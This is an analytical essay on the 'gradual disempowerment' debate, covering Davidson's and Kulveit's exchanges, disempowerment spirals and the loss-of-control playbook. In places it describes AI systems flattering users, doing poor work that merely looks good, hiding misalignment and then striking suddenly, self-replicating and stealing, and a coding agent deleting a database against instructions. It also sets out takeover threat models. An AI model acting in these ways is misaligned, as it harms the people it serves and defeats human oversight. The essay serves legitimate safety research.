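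Extinction requires more than lost influence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed in the discussion after the paper's release that feeding everyone on Earth costs around 1% of the world's current output. In an economy twenty times as large, the same food would cost 0.05% if its price stayed the same. Another participant replied that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would cost something like 100% of current output, or 5% in the larger economy. Scarce land could raise both figures. On these estimates, survival would probably be affordable, and the main uncertainty is whether those who controlled the resources would be willing to pay for it. The paper gives reasons why institutions might stop needing people, but people can sometimes survive without being useful to those in power. An argument that they would die out also needs a claim about the goals of whoever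 or whatever is in control.

### The adviser who would have warned everyone

Greenblatt's main objection was similar to Christiano's earlier objection to the production web. Suppose developers learn to build AI systems that faithfully serve whoever uses them, at little extra cost. Politicians and shareholders could then ask these systems what would happen if they handed over more decisions. Those who were told they would lose all their power would do something else. They would do so out of ordinary selfishness, without needing to be public-spirited or to coordinate with anyone.

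Greenblatt added that people who own capital could let their own AI systems manage it. Such a system could copy whatever strategies other systems used to gain influence, so its owner should keep roughly the same share of the world's wealth. He thought some people might still use AI to seize power from others, but considered that a different problem with different remedies.

Kulveit replied that this credits powerful individuals with more control than they have even today. A prime minister or chief executive pursues some personal goals, but also serves the institution, responds to pressure from all sides and tries not to harm voters or shareholders too obviously. Institutions will build and run most AI systems and align them with their own purposes, so it is unclear who the "we" asking for advice would be. Kulveit imagined a well-behaved AI telling a worried citizen that the country was indeed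 on a path to gradual disempowerment and needed to reform its government completely. The AI could offer some mental health advice, but couldn't help with anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and overseers loyal to the government were watching. Duvenaud has since argued that governments are unlikely to let citizens have AI capable of organising an effective protest, and would keep the most capable models for themselves.

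Good advice might not help even when people can get it. Steven Byrnes pointed out that Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, imposed price controls even though he could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have advised against them. Byrnes suspected that an AI built to satisfy people's preferences would not make them wiser than they wanted to be. Some problems can be solved only if nearly everyone takes the advice. A race, for example, would continue if half the relevant officials let their advisers negotiate an end to it and the other half refused.

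One of Kulveit's co-authors illustrated the disagreement with a simple model. Two teams of people and AI systems compete, and the more powerful one survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while team B adds the condition that its human members must stay in charge. The co-author predicted that team A would survive, but its human members would no longer be in power. Greenblatt questioned why only one team could survive, and thought much depended on whether team B's condition would set the team back once or continually.

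Slower growth eventually matters much more than a one-time loss. If team A grows by 50% a year and team B by 40%, B is half as powerful as A after ten years and an eighth as powerful after thirty. But if B loses 20% at the start and then grows as fast as A, it remains four-fifths as powerful indefinitely. Checking every decision with a person seems to slow growth permanently, whereas building a trustworthy AI representative and then leaving it to work seems closer to a one-time loss. Greenblatt's objection is therefore much stronger if people can safely hand over decisions to an AI and keep only the power to choose what it pursues.

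Duvenaud acknowledged that he wasn't certain who was right. He thought the question was whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He compared humanity to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them, but other humans care only about their own growth. Those humans create wealth faster than the representatives can and bid up the price of the land, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell the forest and go broke paying rent. This outcome depends on some humans having no obligation to the monkeys. If every human in the city worked faithfully for some monkey, the forest could still change hands, but only between monkeys.

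## Davidson's objection: the risk reduces to misalignment or concentrated power

If every person in Duvenaud's imaginary city worked faithfully for some monkey, the forest would still belong to monkeys, though a few rich ones might end up owning all of it. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has also studied AI-assisted coups, makes a similar objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He wrote these notes after a couple of days with the paper and labelled them "very rough". Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, and several others replied under the post.

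### The dilemma

Davidson argues that if AI systems are seriously misaligned, they may seek power, which is the familiar risk of takeover. If they are well aligned, the people who own capital and hold high office can keep telling them what to do. Most other people may lose their influence, but Davidson calls that power concentration, because some humans still control the future.

Davidson knew of no version of gradual disempowerment that took power from everyone without misalignment and was about as plausible as power-seeking AI or an AI-assisted coup. He thought all humans could conceivably lose power even if developers solved alignment, but he guessed that this was ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

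If someone gives those last two outcomes a combined chance of 20%, one reading of Davidson's ratio implies a 2% chance of total disempowerment with aligned AI. One of the paper's authors objected that a danger can be less likely than a coup and still deserve attention, and Davidson softened his wording. His estimate also leaves out AI that is only somewhat misaligned, which he considers the most distinctive case. He also counts any future in which a few hundred people keep control as power concentration, even if everyone else has lost as much as they would in Kulveit's story.

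Davidson grants that the paper describes a new route to concentrated power. In gradual disempowerment, an elite lets markets and culture take their course until nobody else has any influence, rather than setting out to seize control as in a coup. In the country from the opening example, a law against treason might deter a minister from plotting a coup, but it wouldn't apply to fifteen years of ordinary decisions to automate.

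### Who gets the income

Davidson argues that people would no longer earn wages, but some would still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can quickly make more of them, and competition would push their pay down towards the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them little to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax over half of it and give the money to people.

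Davidson sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own capital, since a person could let them run a business without oversight and still keep the profits. He does expect much greater inequality. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, likewise warn that capital's share of income may rise greatly and leave people without savings unable to support themselves.

Kulveit replied that the paper's point about dependence on the state applies to capital as well as taxes. Kulveit's later essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) points out that ownership is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company, and that it lasts only while somebody is willing and able to enforce it. Davidson asked why this dependence would matter more than it does now, when property already depends entirely on the state. Another participant, answering for Kulveit,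 said that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

Humans could also keep their property rights while their property lost its importance. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, a post that Kulveit recommended, Beren Millidge compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries. New wealth came from factories, mines and railways, and the industrialists who built that wealth often started with a small loan. Landowners could have tried to invest in everything, but that is difficult even today. Index funds mostly hold established companies, while new companies account for much of the growth.

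The participant who answered for Kulveit noted that most Americans and Canadians at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another reader pointed out that the same restrictions would apply to AI systems at least as strictly as to people. The restrictions would therefore favour people with access over people without it, which is also a form of power concentration.

Millidge also argues that some wealth would leak to AI systems. To prevent this, owners would have to charge each system exactly as much as it could afford to pay, and nobody could work that out in a rapidly changing economy. Suppose people own all the capital at first, capital grows by 20% a year, and 5% of each year's growth leaks to AI systems, which reinvest it at the same rate. After *n* years, the share that people own is

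(1.19 / 1.20)^*n*,

or about 66% after fifty years and 19% after two hundred. But if governments tax the AI systems' gains at 50% and give the proceeds to people, the human share falls only to about 91% and stays there. Davidson's economic argument is therefore strong as long as people control a government that can collect the tax. One commenter doubted that this would be easy, because AI systems could disguise their own consumption as business spending.

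AI systems might also have selfish reasons to respect human property. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AI systems with property of their own would leave people's property alone, even if people did no useful work, because seizing it could disrupt the capital markets that the systems relied on. This argument doesn't require well-aligned AI, but it is weaker if AI systems can take property only from humans, since other owners then needn't fear losing theirs.

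A comment under Millidge's post shows how much the aristocratic comparison depends on alignment. If aristocrats had owned, say, 60% of the capital, the equivalent of strongly aligned AI would have been 60% of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. The aristocrats would have heard about every promising new factory and, as long as nobody used violence, would probably have kept their share. Because real industrialists worked for themselves, the aristocracy's decline is better evidence about AI systems with their own interests than about systems that serve their owners.

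### Who decides what people want

Davidson accepts that AI may produce most of the culture people consume, but he expects people with money to decide what sells. He thinks people who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy people who were flourishing. He accepts the paper's warning that ideas harmful to people could spread more easily, but he doubts they would find many customers, because people have a strong survival instinct.

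Kulveit thinks this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. In that case, whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. As an example, Kulveit argued that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan could influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich as they are.

*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* compares people living with far more capable AI to five-year-olds living with their parents. Parents can change what a child wants through pressure or manipulation, but often they only need to explain the consequences or offer something new. The law protects children from some kinds of influence. Kulveit suggests adults might need similar protection from AI, though this would be hard to reconcile with economic theories that assume adults know their own interests.

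Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems producing culture and so would control this influence too. The participant speaking for Kulveit replied that people already own the companies that produce clickbait. Shareholders can get what they want from such a company while its audience regrets the time spent on its content.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Duvenaud accepted Davidson's point that AI systems would keep making things people like as long as people had money to spend. But he expected this to be a small niche beside a much larger culture that machines made for one another, and he feared the larger culture could overrun it. He also described OpenAI's attempt to retire its GPT-4o model when it released GPT-5 in 2025. So many users had grown attached to the old model that the company couldn't ignore their protests. Duvenaud conceded that this wasn't disempowerment, since the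 users got what they wanted. Customer demand kept the model running, as Davidson would expect, though the model had helped create that demand.

### Do leaders control their institutions?

Davidson finds it hardest to imagine the most powerful people losing control. He names Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies, and asks how aligned AI could end up disempowering them. They would want truthful AI advisers, which would warn them. They would be few enough to negotiate, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish the others for breaking an agreement. He suggests that, at worst, they could retreat to bunkers while their AI systems competed above ground, then take control of the winnings.

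This resembles Shulman's argument in the 2021 exchange about the production web. Kulveit answered much as he had answered Greenblatt, by doubting that a few dozen people really control large states and companies. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, grew out of organisations that collected customs for the king from around the 13th century. The king once had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in his name, but he no longer has much say over them and cannot spend the money.

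Kulveit therefore poses his own dilemma about whom the American government's AI systems would serve. If they serve the government as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions that no human really makes. If they serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the systems' goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people.

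Constitutional checks partly answer Davidson's first question. If no official can redirect the government's AI systems alone, the same rule that keeps an official from turning them into a private army also keeps that official from correcting them. A legislature could still correct them, so Kulveit also has to explain why elected bodies would fail to agree on a correction while they still had the power to make one.

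One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested such a reason. A leader might accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then takes over their domain. If enough leaders did this, others would have to follow to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have no obviously correct way to divide the gains. Davidson replied that a leader with properly aligned AI could hand over to a system that represented their interests, so the bargain must involve misalignment. The co-author disagreed, arguing that people already trade the long term for the short term and that more powerful tools would help them do it on a larger scale.

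### How kings lost power

Kulveit used the monarchy to show that a ruler can keep formal power after losing real power, and Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the British crown lost control "very gradually", as Parliament and the press took over the important decisions. A commenter under Davidson's post objected that the process involved a lot of bloodshed. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. His son regained the throne on stricter terms. James II defied Parliament again and lost the throne to a successor who gave up most royal powers. The commenter also cited the American Revolution, which began over unpopular taxes, and the execution of Louis XVI in France. In the commenter's account, British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully at Parliament's request only after these events.

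The commenter thought the equivalent with AI would be violent takeovers in some countries, followed by bloodless surrender in others. Suppose automated ministries in two countries lock out their governments and defeat the police who try to get back in. The government of a third country might then let its own systems write the budget, and someone looking only at that country would see gradual disempowerment. This reverses the order of the staged account, because the seizures cause the peaceful loss of power. Preventing them would therefore also protect the third country.

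The commenter simplified the history. Parliament, for example, imposed many of the taxes that angered the American colonists. The rebels also had their own goals, so they resemble power-seeking AI more than systems that follow instructions. If violence was necessary, the example supports Davidson, because it suggests that leaders lose power only when someone is willing to take it. But Kulveit needs only the weaker claim that an office can keep its title and ceremonies after losing its power, and the British monarchy supports that claim however it lost its power.

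Another commenter offered a less violent explanation. Medieval kings were useful to the nobility because they settled disputes between lords, and they depended on the lords' support. When kings began to gather real power for themselves, the nobility lost its old reason for having them. This explanation is closer to Kulveit's mechanism, in which people keep their influence only while others need them.

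The commenter who had stressed the bloodshed also thought that ideas played some part. The best writers were mostly commoners, and some aristocrats who read them sincerely came to believe that they should give up power. AI systems might persuade people in the same way. But the French court tolerated Voltaire's hostile opinions partly because few of its defenders were as witty, and AI could make wit plentiful. Even if people who favoured human control funded only 1% of the AI systems producing content, those systems might produce content about as engaging as the rest, and audiences could choose the message they preferred. This argument assumes that there is a limit to how engaging content can be. It also assumes that audiences' preferences remain their own, which Kulveit disputes.

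### AI that is only somewhat misaligned

Davidson also considers a case between these two, in which AI doesn't seek power but doesn't fully serve people either. It might do good work where users can check it and neglect the rest, or flatter them when they need to hear the truth. He compares this to Christiano's slow loss of control, perhaps with somewhat better alignment. He considers it a distinct threat that deserves some thought, but he isn't convinced it is plausible.

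His main doubt is whether such a state would last. Gradual disempowerment takes years, during which people could put millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If the systems were aligned well enough to make progress, they would help produce better-aligned successors, which would make faster progress. If they secretly sabotaged the research, they would be power-seeking AI, and the danger would be takeover.

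He also considers AI systems that don't try to sabotage alignment research but do it poorly because training has rewarded them for work that merely looks good. They wouldn't hide their failures once they had their reward, so people would probably notice the problem and try to fix it. Those attempts might produce properly aligned AI or, by accident, AI that seeks power. But Davidson admits that AI might remain in between, neither properly aligned nor seeking power.

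One possible reason is that alignment may become harder as AI systems become more capable and take on more complicated work. Suppose each generation of systems removes half the faults it inherits, but its new work introduces ten more. The number of faults then settles at twenty, because removing half leaves ten and the new work adds ten. The systems stay in the intermediate state indefinitely, even though every generation makes progress.

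Companies might also decline to use a solution that researchers found. The co-author who described the hundred-year bargain expected that safer AI would perform much worse, so competition would discourage people from adopting it. Davidson's instability argument is mainly about whether the research would succeed, and this objection would apply even if it did.

Davidson tried to make the strongest case for the intermediate state. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies, spread across several rival blocs, in a world where using somewhat misaligned systems gives people an advantage. The users adopt beliefs that excuse this. They come to think that AI deserves a growing share of the economy, or stop caring what happens in twenty years, and they prefer AI that plays down the danger. A cautious minority invests its money and keeps some control for a while, but it has to use the same systems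 to keep up. Eventually the systems direct more than 99% of the resources towards their own goals and give their owners only a tiny benefit.

In this story, hundreds of officials and executives would have to agree to stop. They aren't about to die, and they believe nothing important is being lost. They also can't verify one another's promises. Before trusting another country's AI to keep an agreement, a government would want its own AI to inspect that system's code and training data. The other country would refuse for fear that the inspecting AI was a spy, which it couldn't rule out without first inspecting that AI.

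Davidson found the story coherent but thought such a large cultural change unlikely. Culture often changes when older generations die, and he didn't expect that to happen here. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that old people usually lose influence well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch with decision-makers. The paper predicts that nearly everyone will lose influence in much the same way.

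He then tried to make the case assuming alignment is solved. In this scenario, companies know how to build truthful AI but stop selling it because it makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery. The companies deceive themselves about this too, so even their owners get no honest warnings. A few people who want the truth might still build AI that serves them faithfully, but they own less than 1% of the world's wealth and would lose any vote on how to use the rest. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he thought AI would have to be truthful wherever people could check it, and that this honesty might carry over to questions they couldn't check. He also thought companies could keep truthful models for their own use.

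### Aligned to whom?

Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment requires neither misalignment in this sense nor concentrated power. Under a much stronger definition, aligned AI carries out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. Kulveit accepts that gradual disempowerment requires misalignment in that stronger sense. But almost any future that people would regret on reflection would then count as misalignment, so this version of Davidson's claim is close to true by definition.

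Davidson disagreed even about the weaker definition. He said that if AI met it, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. Another participant pointed out that AI this well aligned presumably wouldn't seek much power either, and suggested Davidson meant that gradual disempowerment is the smaller danger overall if it is a danger only when AI is this well aligned. Davidson confirmed this.

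That comparison depends on how likely alignment is. Let A mean that AI is aligned in the weaker sense, G that all humans gradually lose power, and S that power-seeking AI causes a catastrophe. Assuming that G happens only with A and S only without it, Davidson is comparing

P(A) × P(G | A) with P(not A) × P(S | not A).

Suppose gradual disempowerment has a 10% chance of happening if AI is aligned, and takeover by power-seeking AI has a 30% chance if it isn't. If alignment has a 50% chance of success, the overall risk is 5% for gradual disempowerment and 15% for takeover by power-seeking AI. If alignment has an 80% chance of success, the risks are 8% and 6%. Two people could therefore agree on the 10% and 30% figures but disagree about which risk is greater, because one is more optimistic about alignment.

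Even a precise definition leaves open whom the AI serves. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi expects people to lose power by default even if developers align AI to "a given user and developer". Duvenaud argues that giving every maker of short videos an aligned AI wouldn't stop the market from rewarding clickbait. He also expects governments to demand systems that never refuse their orders. He expects politicians to fight over the instructions given to everyone else's AI, and perhaps to add a line that favours their own supporters.

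Calling the invented country's procurement system "aligned" doesn't specify whether it serves the company that built it, the minister, the ministry or the public. If it serves the minister against the public, Davidson's concept of concentrated power describes the result well. If it serves the ministry, the minister may have no more control than anybody else, which is the possibility that concerns Kulveit.

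A shared definition of alignment would settle some of the argument. In the hundred-year bargain, for example, the AI is aligned if alignment means following the leader's instructions, but misaligned if it means protecting the leader's long-term interests. Davidson and the co-author could agree on either meaning without changing their predictions.

Even with a shared definition, Davidson and Kulveit would still disagree about how strong competition is and whether a few leaders could agree to limit it. They would also disagree about whether governments would protect the property of people they no longer needed, and whether leaders control their institutions even now. A definition also wouldn't show how long AI could remain only somewhat misaligned.

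Another disagreement is partly about values. Suppose AI systems persuade most citizens, without lying to them, that machines should run the country, and the citizens vote for it. Davidson's argument about cultural demand suggests that the citizens used their influence and got what they wanted, while Kulveit's comparison with a five-year-old suggests that they may have lost that influence before they voted. More evidence about how AI persuades people would help, but it wouldn't determine which changes of mind count as a loss of power.

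Misalignment need not be the whole problem, even if Davidson is right that gradual disempowerment always requires some of it. One commenter noted that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if the economy still needed people. Another added that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and thought this was because the governments needed them. Whether an AI system's faults are catastrophic could therefore depend on whether a country still needs its people.

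## Weakened capacity to respond as the link between erosion and takeover

The staged account has to explain why a slow loss of influence would make a later seizure of power easier. In the invented country, the lockout works because the officials who could have run procurement by hand have retired. Two publications offer more general explanations. In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (2025), Raymond Douglas (a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment") and Owen Cotton-Barratt describe how people can lose the ability to respond to a threat. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe how AI systems can gain so much access that a single fault becomes a disaster.

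### Threats that weaken the response

Douglas and Cotton-Barratt define a disempowerment spiral as a feedback loop in which a threat reduces someone's capacity to respond to it, which lets the threat do more damage. They offer it as a possible answer to the common question of why people facing an existential risk wouldn't just stop if things got bad enough.

The main example is a city that organised crime gradually takes over. The criminals intimidate witnesses, corrupt officers and build a reputation that keeps opponents quiet, rather than simply overpowering the police, and each success makes the next one easier. HIV similarly destroys the immune system that should fight it, but the patient usually dies of another infection that would otherwise have been minor.

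The criminals weaken the city on purpose and then control it, as a power-seeking AI might. HIV weakens the body without intent, and the damage lets another infection spread. The staged account is mostly like the HIV case. Ordinary decisions to delegate weaken a society, and a misaligned system that had no part in those decisions may then defeat it. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt allow for both patterns. In most of their examples the damage is broad, so it also leaves the victim open to new threats. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is similar in form but ends in collapse rather than a seizure of power.

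The capacity to respond can be divided into three parts. Reasoning capacity is the ability to notice a problem and work out what to do, which a country loses if infiltrators tamper with its intelligence reports. Implementation capacity is the ability to carry out the plan, which a country may lose when an enemy bombs its semiconductor factories. Coordination capacity is the ability of groups to work together, which political polarisation can damage even when many individuals understand the danger. A failure of the telephone network would damage all three.

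AI could also strengthen each of these capacities, and Douglas and Cotton-Barratt expect that new tools could increase them radically. A ministry with good AI might forecast floods better and repair bridges faster than its human staff did, so a country could lose many human skills and still become better at handling most emergencies. The exception is an emergency that the AI systems themselves cause, because the ministry can't then rely on its best tools. The staged account therefore requires only that society become less able to respond to emergencies caused by AI.

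### The point of no return

At some point in a spiral, people pass a critical threshold and can no longer bring the threat under control without outside help. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt stress that this typically happens well before people lose all their power. A cult member, for example, may still have a job and a bank account but be too isolated and dependent to leave.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Let *T* be the size of a threat and *R* a country's capacity to respond, which starts at 100. Each year the threat grows by half, people reduce it by an amount equal to 6% of their capacity, and it destroys capacity equal to a fifth of its own size. The next year's values are

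*T*′ = 1.5*T* − 0.06*R* and *R*′ = *R* − 0.2*T*.

If the threat starts at 10, it disappears within five years and the country keeps about 93% of its capacity. If it starts at 12, the country still has 88% of its capacity after five years, but the threat is growing, and by the fifteenth year the country has no capacity left.

A threat can outgrow the response even without a disempowerment spiral. If the country's capacity never fell, a threat that started at 12 would stay at 12, but one that started at 13 would still outgrow the response.

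Douglas and Cotton-Barratt argue that a takeover by misaligned AI probably includes a period in which people lose power. Unless the AI improves extremely quickly, they expect it to use the resources it has to gather more. But an AI could do this while people stayed just as capable, like the threat that starts at 13. In that case, preventing erosion wouldn't be enough to stop the takeover, though increasing people's capacity might be.

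Douglas and Cotton-Barratt also claim, more broadly, that most existential risk would have something of the character of a spiral, though they admit, "We don't have a tight argument." They point out that asteroids and other outside dangers seem much less likely to destroy humanity this century than dangers from within. People have reasonable control over their surroundings today, so a catastrophe nobody wanted would mean that they had lost some of it. That is close to true by definition, and it doesn't show that losing some control would lead to losing more. They also find gradual stories easier to think of than abrupt ones, but this may have more to do with storytelling than with AI.

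Nearly all the examples in *Disempowerment spirals* are failures, so it is hard to tell how often people escape. Many people leave cults, drugs can keep HIV under control, and prosecutors have broken the hold of organised crime on some cities. But such recoveries often depend on doctors, national governments or other outsiders. A single country might get similar help from its neighbours, but humanity has no outsiders to help it.

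Douglas and Cotton-Barratt think the best objection may be that humanity was never powerful enough, because it can't see large dangers coming or coordinate against them. If so, a catastrophe needn't involve any loss of capacity. They consider this a stretch, since people would probably still have been in control of the process in its early stages.

One reader thought "Gradual Disempowerment" mostly described concentrated power but accepted part of its argument. The reader expected people to keep control as long as AI systems didn't lie egregiously, didn't gain strong legal rights before people could be confident of their alignment, and didn't operate during a global war. The reader agreed that if any of these conditions failed, feedback would make it difficult to restore. On this view, feedback could make a failure permanent even if something else caused it.

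Douglas and Cotton-Barratt conclude that researchers should focus less on how a catastrophe ends and more on the earlier period when people can still prevent it. It is hard to know when that period is over, because an organisation often can't tell whether it can do something until it tries. Another reader compared this to a bank that looks sound until its depositors ask for their money. The parliament in the invented country learned that it had passed the threshold only when it voted to go back.

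### Would people react in time?

One reader doubted that societies would let themselves weaken like this. The reader argued that people didn't take airport security seriously before the attacks of September 11 because nothing similar had happened, and that the American government then overreacted with an enormous amount of surveillance. The reader compared societies to animals that fight back when attacked, rather than trees that anyone can chop down. The reader also put spending on AI safety at $100 million to $200 million and the American military budget at $800 billion to $1 trillion, and argued that governments would have plenty of money to redirect if AI began to do serious damage.

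Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, similarly argued that people making forecasts often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster. Marx, for instance, predicted that the ruling classes would not act to prevent a bloody revolution. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people might interrupt it, and people often confuse a prediction of disaster with a warning about what will happen if nobody acts.

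Schubert didn't claim that people always act in time. One commenter pointed out that the crisis before the First World War lasted more than a month, yet diplomats failed to stop it. Schubert later listed conditions that make people more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster. The disaster may arrive too quickly, be hard to observe, or seem less urgent than other concerns. Even if people notice it, conflict or free-riding may prevent them from acting, or the problem may be technically harder than they expected.

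A disempowerment spiral could create several of these conditions by itself, for instance by corrupting the information people rely on or turning them against one another. The argument that people will react is stronger when the early damage hurts, as a series of blackouts would, than when it feels like progress. For example, someone who types a sentence and gets back a finished research report may feel more powerful, although the AI supplied all the details.

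If societies do react to visible damage, a power-seeking AI has a good reason to avoid causing it. One reader thought such an AI's main advantages over human governments would be speed and coherent decisions, so it would do better to appear aligned and then strike suddenly. The reader who cited September 11 also worried more about an attack that took the damage from none to total in a day.

This objection works well against a spiral like the one in the city, where the attacker does the weakening, but less well against one like HIV. A hidden AI doesn't need to weaken a society if competition and delegation are already doing so. Its good behaviour could even encourage people to give it more authority, and they might then pass the critical threshold without noticing any damage.

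The European conquests of the Americas show how a quick seizure of power can depend on earlier weakness. Colonial rule spread over centuries, but Cortés and Pizarro won their decisive victories quickly, with better weapons and many local allies. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532, just as the empire was emerging from a civil war. A writer who had used these conquests as precedents for AI takeover later accepted that they required some disarray, but thought enough disarray was relatively common. If so, an AI might only have to wait for an ordinary political crisis, and decades of erosion would matter less.

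How much erosion matters also depends on how strong the AI is. Suppose a takeover succeeds if the AI's strength, *S*, is greater than society's capacity to respond, and erosion reduces that capacity from 100 to 70. Erosion then raises the chance that an attempt succeeds by

P(70 < *S* ≤ 100).

An AI with a strength of 300 would win with or without erosion, and one with a strength of 40 would lose either way. Erosion changes the outcome only for an AI in between. This calculation assumes that erosion doesn't also strengthen the AI, but Stix and colleagues are mainly concerned with how people's decisions could strengthen it.

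### The state of vulnerability

Official definitions of "loss of control" vary. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models can deceive people and evade safety tests, use the term for events ranging from severe damage that people can eventually contain to human extinction.

Stix and colleagues expect AI systems to become more capable and governments and companies to gain more from using them in high-stakes work such as defence. An organisation may be careful at first, but competition and expected profits will push it to give the systems broader permissions. They argue that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system has, or could obtain by itself, enough ability, resources and authority to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it.

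People can create this situation themselves by misjudging a system, accepting more risk because the system is useful, or trying to keep up with competitors. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues collected, American utilities hand much of the electricity grid to AI systems that turn out to be pursuing the wrong target, and widespread blackouts follow. Apollo Research has since looked more closely at another high-stakes use, automating AI research, and in June 2026 published a map of how it could lead to a loss of control.

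AI systems could also create the vulnerability by getting around the limits people set. In one scenario, a system breaks into other computers, runs illicit copies of itself on them and steals billions of dollars. Such a system is presumably misaligned already, so the cause of a takeover is present before the vulnerability has fully developed. This route therefore gives less support to the staged account, in which ordinary decisions must come before the seizure of power.

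The trigger can be misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as intended for some other reason. When users asked some of OpenAI's early language models about a rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead, which harmed nobody. A coding system did more damage in 2025, when it deleted a production database despite instructions not to change anything. These cases support the most convincing part of the argument, that the harm from a fault depends heavily on what the faulty system can affect. They don't show that a society will give any system enough access for a fault to cause a catastrophe.

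Stix and colleagues define the state of vulnerability so that a trigger is enough to cause a loss of control. The claim that a trigger would lead to disaster is therefore partly true by definition, and the main empirical question is whether societies will reach such a state. Stix and colleagues expect that they will, and call avoiding it "implausible", because of rising capabilities and economic incentives. Yet they also recommend trying to avoid it as the most robust response available today. Governments have a selfish interest in stopping each other from taking the risk, since a loss of control that began in one country could kill people everywhere.

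### If alignment were solved

Stix and colleagues see two possibilities once society is vulnerable. In one, a "safe world", no relevant system ever becomes misaligned or seriously malfunctions while in service. They consider this highly unlikely and say nobody could reliably prove it in advance. Apollo Research adds in its summary that no complex technology has yet met this standard.

In an "unsafe world", the loss of control happens either at once or later, and until then it is "suspended". Safeguards may be preventing it, a system may be quietly accumulating resources, or the trigger may not have occurred yet, and people may not know which. Stix and colleagues conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice", because each change in a system's abilities, uses or permissions changes the risk again.

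Repeated risks don't always make disaster inevitable, though. A small risk that stays constant adds up, as with the government that approved 1,000 uses of AI, and 2% a year comes to about 64% over fifty years. But if the risk started at 2% and halved each year, the total would never exceed about 4%. Commercial flying has become much safer even though aircraft still malfunction. Stix and colleagues have reason to doubt that AI would follow the same pattern, because new systems and uses could bring new faults as quickly as people fixed the old ones. But they don't estimate how quickly the risk would change, so their conclusion that society would almost certainly face a loss of control eventually depends on an assumption about that rate.

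Stix and colleagues also argue that solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger, because AI systems would still malfunction. Kulveit and colleagues likewise believe that aligning individual systems isn't enough, but they worry about what happens to people when the systems keep working as intended.

The claim is more convincing for accidents than for takeover. A faulty controller could black out a continent, but it wouldn't lie to the engineers who came to replace it or have a plan for governing afterwards. A fault could conceivably change a system's goals, but the system would then be misaligned. Even if developers could permanently prevent misalignment, the remaining faults could still kill many people without any AI seizing control.

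Aligned systems might also help contain a faulty one. Stix and colleagues' argument that solving alignment isn't enough would therefore be stronger if many systems were likely to fail together, as they do in Christiano's correlated automation failure. They recommend studying how failures could spread from one system to another, but their argument doesn't include an estimate of how often this would happen.

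### Lost ability and granted access

Douglas and Cotton-Barratt are concerned with people becoming weaker, while Stix and colleagues are concerned with AI systems gaining access. A country with thousands of well-trained officials would still be vulnerable in Stix and colleagues' sense if it let one AI system command its army. A country that lost all its experienced officials but only let its AI systems give advice would struggle in an emergency, though no system would yet have the authority to cause one. The invented country made both mistakes, and retraining its officials would not have changed the systems' permissions.

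A spiral can pass its critical threshold without a triggering event, since the threat only has to keep growing faster than people can contain it. A state of vulnerability, by contrast, could in principle last forever if no system malfunctioned. To treat vulnerability as a stage of takeover, one must also assume that the eventual malfunction is misalignment and that the misaligned system would try to keep control.

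Another difference is whether erosion is harmful in itself. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt allow that a spiral can leave its victims alive but permanently weaker. They suggest that a pandemic could pass separate points at which people can no longer limit its spread, economic development is permanently set back, important institutions disappear and, finally, everyone dies. A society could therefore suffer a lasting loss even if no AI exploited its weakness.

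Stix and colleagues care about vulnerability because of what it might lead to. They exclude human disempowerment from their study because of its "uncertain nature". Their method would also have trouble measuring it, because they judged how bad each scenario was by its economic cost. By that measure, people who lost all their influence but became 20% richer would appear to have gained.

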